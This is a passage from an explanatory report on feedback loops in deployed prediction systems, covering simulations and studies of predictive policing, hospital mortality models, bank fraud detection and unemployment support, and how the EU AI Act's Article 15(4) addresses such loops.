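- An observation of a deployed system examines what a model in use predicted, or what people did with its predictions.
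- A causal estimate of the loop measures how much a model's earlier decisions changed its later predictions. This requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

Most published evidence of feedback loops comes from simulations. Researchers have most closely studied predictive policing, in which software assigns patrols based on past crime records.

### Drug crime in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compares police records in Oakland, California, with a measure of crime that doesn't depend on the police. Lum and Isaac combined a synthetic population, built to match the city's real residents, with a 2011 national survey on drug use to estimate the number of drug users in every grid square. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two clusters of neighbourhoods with largely non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as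 many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large US vendor, on Oakland's drug crime records for each day of 2011. As in earthquake models, each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in the same place. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups had about equal estimated rates of drug use.

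That result involves no loop, because the predictions didn't affect the records. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes into later predictions. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would be in the places it had already targeted. This simulation on real records shows how the predictions change if patrols find more crime, but it doesn't measure how much more they find.

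In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied to several objections. One was that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum answered that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. Another was that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because surveys measure it independently, which makes it useful for testing police records. But the loop could be weaker for burglary, which victims often report to the police.

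### Why patrols return to the same place

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn model. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a ball for every recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the area it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

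If crime is equally common in both areas, the share of patrols going to A settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. With 80 balls for A and 20 for B, the share usually ends up within a few points of 80 percent. The officer never learns that crime is equally common in both areas, because extra patrols in A produce extra records that seem to justify them.

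If the crime rates differ, the process runs away. Let x be A's share of the balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances of discovering a crime on a visit to each area. A's expected share of new balls is

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B).

This is below x whenever λ_B is higher than λ_A, so A's share tends to keep falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to the area with more crime, even if the two areas' crime rates are 10 and 11 percent.

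The runaway can be very slow, though. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and the rates are 10 and 11 percent, the formula implies that B's share reaches 60 percent only after about 14,200 more recorded crimes, which would take around 370 years at one visit a day. For areas this similar, the records that the police start with matter much more than the runaway.

The model converges on one area faster when crime rates differ more or old records expire. Ensign and colleagues tested an urn model, in which balls represent crime records, with data from the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime. The areas started with 609 and 379 balls and had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. Each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model converged on sending every patrol to the first area, although that area had only an estimated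 56.7 percent of the two areas' drug crime.

### Correcting for where the police went

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discovered crimes before updating the model. The chance of keeping a record equals the chance that the officer would have gone to the other area. Suppose the officer makes 90 of 100 visits to A and 10 to B, and discovers a crime on one in ten visits to each. The log then has nine crimes in A and one in B. Keeping 10 percent of A's records and 90 percent of B's leaves an average of 0.9 records from each area, which correctly indicates equal crime rates.

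This has the same effect as weighting each record by 1 divided by the chance of a patrol, the correction that a lender can use after accepting some applicants at random. It works because the police know how they chose where to patrol, and it requires them to keep visiting both areas.

The filter doesn't require any changes to the prediction software. Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm 300 times over a simulated year, training it each day on data from the previous 180 days. Without the filter, the patrol shares varied widely between runs and didn't converge to the crime rates. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the correct share.

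Crime reports from residents reduce the problem because they don't depend on where officers went. The table gives the long-run share of patrols that the first Oakland area would receive, calculated from the urn formula without the filter. The calculation assumes that residents report crime in proportion to the true rate.

| Weight of residents' reports | Compared with the second-highest area | Compared with a randomly chosen area |
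|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 66% |
| Correct share | 57% | 61% |

Counting reports at equal weight removes most of the error. The police could remove the rest by filtering only the discovered crimes and counting every report at the same weight, wherever the officer went. Ensign and colleagues also give extra weight to reports from the area that the officer didn't visit. Applied together as written, their two changes overcorrect slightly. In the comparison of the two highest areas, the first would get 55.2 percent of patrols instead of 56.7 percent.

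A bigger limitation is that neither discovered nor reported crimes may reflect the true rates. If two areas have equal crime but officers record twice as much of it in one, the filter for discovered crimes gives that area two thirds of the patrols. If residents of one area distrust the police and report less crime, their area gets too few patrols. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solutions might fail if the data don't reflect true crime rates. The filter removes the bias that patrol decisions create, but not the bias in how residents report crime and officers record it.

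### Later simulations of policing

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) examined these differences in reporting and recording in *Bias in algorithms* (2022). FRA simulated the crimes, basing only some parameters on real data, so its results are weaker evidence than those of a simulation that uses real records. FRA assumed that the police record a third of all crimes and that a patrol makes detection five times as likely.

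FRA's first simulation had two districts with the same crime rate, but the police initially sent 20 percent of patrols to one and 80 percent to the other. When they allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed the same. When they used naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning classifier, all patrols went to the second district after about 40 weeks. Even when the initial split was equal, naive Bayes eventually sent every patrol to one district. In ten runs, each district ended up with all the patrols five times, though one run took more than 400 weeks to reach that point.

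FRA's results show that allocating patrols proportionally, without machine learning, also produces a runaway feedback loop if crime rates differ and residents report few crimes, as the urn model predicts. This contradicts FRA's statement at one point that a loop may occur only when the police use machine learning. Patrols could also concentrate in the district with less crime, because crime there was easier to see or because its residents reported more than twice as much of it.

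The second simulation covered 25 neighbourhoods and concentrated patrols on the five with the highest predicted crime. Those five started with 50 percent more recorded crime, although the true rates were equal everywhere. After a simulated year, the predicted gap had grown. A loop also formed when the initial records were accurate, because the concentrated patrols distorted the new records. This helps explain why FRA found that correcting historical data alone didn't seem very effective. Regularisation, which penalises extreme predictions, had some success. FRA recommends combining it with filtering and with efforts to increase crime reporting, especially where trust in the police is low.

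*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore to compare three systems. Bias between neighbourhoods grew in most scenarios, but it could subside and then intensify again when the pattern of crime changed. Racial bias grew in fewer scenarios. The researchers didn't run the simulation for longer because they couldn't then have distinguished the feedback loop's effects from real changes in crime. These results suggest that the urn model, in which bias keeps growing steadily, is too simple to describe a real city, but the patrols were simulated.

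### Observations of deployed policing systems

The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, notes that there have been few independent studies of predictive policing software because vendors don't publish their raw data. It analysed PredPol's predictions in 38 jurisdictions. In most of them, Black and Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted areas than of the jurisdiction as a whole. Many White neighbourhoods had no crime predictions, while a nearby community of colour could have thousands.

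The Markup observed a deployed system, but its comparison can't show that a feedback loop caused the pattern. Bias in the original records, real differences in crime, or both could produce the same pattern.

An experiment in Los Angeles came closer to a causal estimate. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared days randomly assigned to have an algorithm choose patrol locations with days assigned to crime analysts, and found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

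The experiment estimates the algorithm's effect on arrests relative to that of human analysts, who may have relied on equally biased records. It doesn't estimate the effect on later predictions. The two methods alternated in the same districts, so both shaped the records the algorithm used for its next predictions.

Human predictions can also change the outcomes used to judge them. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) studies officers in England and Wales who predict whether serious abuse will recur. If an officer predicts a high risk and the police respond, the response may prevent further abuse and make a correct prediction look wrong. The paper develops methods to adjust for this and still finds that the officers predicted poorly. Researchers can therefore address part of the problem with real records, but this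 study involves no model that retrains on the results.

### A hospital model that hides its own successes

When a medical model's predictions lead to effective treatment, they can bias the data used to train later models. Suppose 100 patients a year have a condition with a 40 percent risk of death, and treatment halves the risk. A hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least 30 percent. The first model predicts 40 percent, so the hospital treats all 100 patients, and 20 die. A new model trained on that year's records predicts 20 percent, so the hospital stops the treatment and 40 die. The next model, trained on the new records, predicts 40 percent again.

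In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this problem with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors acted on a model's warnings and how well the treatment worked, and set each model's cut-off to detect 90 percent of deaths. After one retraining, a model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly classified as low-risk) fell by 9 to 39 percent.

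Another model can cause the same damage. A mortality model built after the simulated introduction of a model for acute kidney injury lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity. The researchers found no updating method that worked in every setting, and suggested that hospitals may need to record when doctors use a model's predictions. The study used simulations on real records and measured accuracy rather than fairness between groups. A fairness gap could arise if doctors respond more often to warnings about one group, because the records would then make that group look healthier than it would be without treatment.

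### A bank that treats every blocked applicant as a fraudster

In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) studied more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a large retail bank, about 1 percent of which were fraudulent. A bank never learns whether an application it blocked was actually fraudulent, but banks commonly use blocked applications as examples of fraud when training later models.

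These labels can quickly outnumber the real cases. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 applicants are fraudsters. The bank's model blocks 60 of them, along with 5 percent of the legitimate applicants, or 495 people. The bank later discovers the 40 fraudsters it missed. Its file now lists 595 cases of fraud, and 83 percent of them are legitimate applicants.

Pombal and colleagues simulated the feedback loop by training models at four successive monthly steps and counting applications blocked by earlier models as fraud in the training data. They set each model's cut-off so that the model appeared to block 5 percent of legitimate applicants, but the share actually blocked rose from 8 to 30 percent in the older age group. They report a threefold rise overall, but the printed figures for the younger group are 15 percent at both the start and the end, which looks like a misprint.

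They then repeated the test with a separate cut-off for each age group, chosen so that both groups had the same false positive rate on the validation data. The gap between the groups' real false positive rates still tended to widen as wrong labels accumulated. The cut-offs equalised the rates on data that no longer counted wrongly blocked people as legitimate. Dropping older training data brought the measured false positive rates closer to the real ones, but widened the gap between the groups.

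This is a simulation that uses applications from a real bank. The researchers supplied the sequence of models and used true labels for blocked people, which a bank would not normally have.

### Help for people at risk of long-term unemployment

Public employment services can use a model to predict who will stay unemployed for a long time, then offer those people training or other help. If the help works, some of the people with the highest predicted risk soon find jobs. A model retrained on their records may classify similar people as not needing help.

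Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, studied the first part of this loop using administrative data from the Swiss public employment service. They simulated how assigning people to support programmes according to predicted risk would change long-term unemployment among men and women. To do this, they had to estimate how the programmes affected people's chances of finding work, as well as who was likely to remain unemployed.

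They found that requiring the predictions to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity made the targeting less effective, both at reducing long-term unemployment overall and at closing the gap between women and men. If women face a higher risk, for example, a rule that selects equal shares of women and men can divert help from the people who need it most.

This study is again a simulation on real records, and it estimates the causal effect of decisions on outcomes. It covers a single deployment and doesn't retrain the model on the results. It is relevant to repeated fair classification because the fairness constraint could make outcomes less equal even before any feedback loop begins.

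### Has anyone tested repeated fair retraining in practice?

Researchers do not appear to have published any measurements of what happens when an organisation applies a fairness constraint each time it retrains a deployed model. Pombal and colleagues came closest, imposing equal false positive rates at each of four steps in a simulation. Davis and colleagues followed surgical models over a long period with repeated updates, but without a fairness constraint.

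A lender with many branches could run such a test by randomly choosing half of them to retrain their models under an equal opportunity constraint and letting the others retrain for accuracy alone. Each half would have to train only on its own records, to avoid the mixing that occurred in Los Angeles. The lender would also need to lend to a small random sample of the applicants each model refused, because it couldn't otherwise measure the true positive rates. After several rounds, the difference between the two halves would show how the constraint had changed both the lending decisions and the later models.

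### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after a provider puts them on the market or into service (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must build these systems to keep biased results out of the data the system later uses, or to limit this as far as possible. They must also address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

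Article 15 doesn't require a particular fairness constraint or set a maximum gap between groups. A provider might comply by filtering records, accepting some applicants at random, or keeping a source of data that the model can't influence. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 more generally, including the challenge of applying its requirements in light of recent machine-learning research.

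It is also unclear when a system "continues to learn". A model that updates itself after every decision clearly does, but a lender that trains a replacement once a year might argue that each model is fixed while in use. In its 2022 report, FRA counts models retrained in batches as continuing to learn, but the report predates the final law and isn't binding.

The rule applies to feedback loops, so it wouldn't cover a data supplier that corrupts the lender's records regardless of the lender's decisions. Article 10 of the Act covers that kind of bias by requiring providers of high-risk systems to look for harmful biases in their training data and take steps to prevent and correct them.

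Providers often need sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to check their systems for bias. FRA noted in 2022 that it was unclear whether EU data protection law allowed them to use such data for this purpose. The AI Act gave providers of high-risk systems a legal basis to do so in exceptional cases. An amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, extends this legal basis to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may process such data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

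The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so Article 15(4) does not yet apply in December 2026. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the original date for them was 2 August 2026. The new date for AI in products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028.

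Some systems discussed here may not be covered. Annex III's credit-assessment category excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. Its law-enforcement category mostly concerns assessments of individuals, so software that only ranks places to patrol may fall outside it.

The rule also won't apply to many existing systems at first. If an organisation puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act generally applies only if the system's design later changes significantly. The provision doesn't mention retraining, so a lender might argue that fitting the same model to new records each year isn't a change of design. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.
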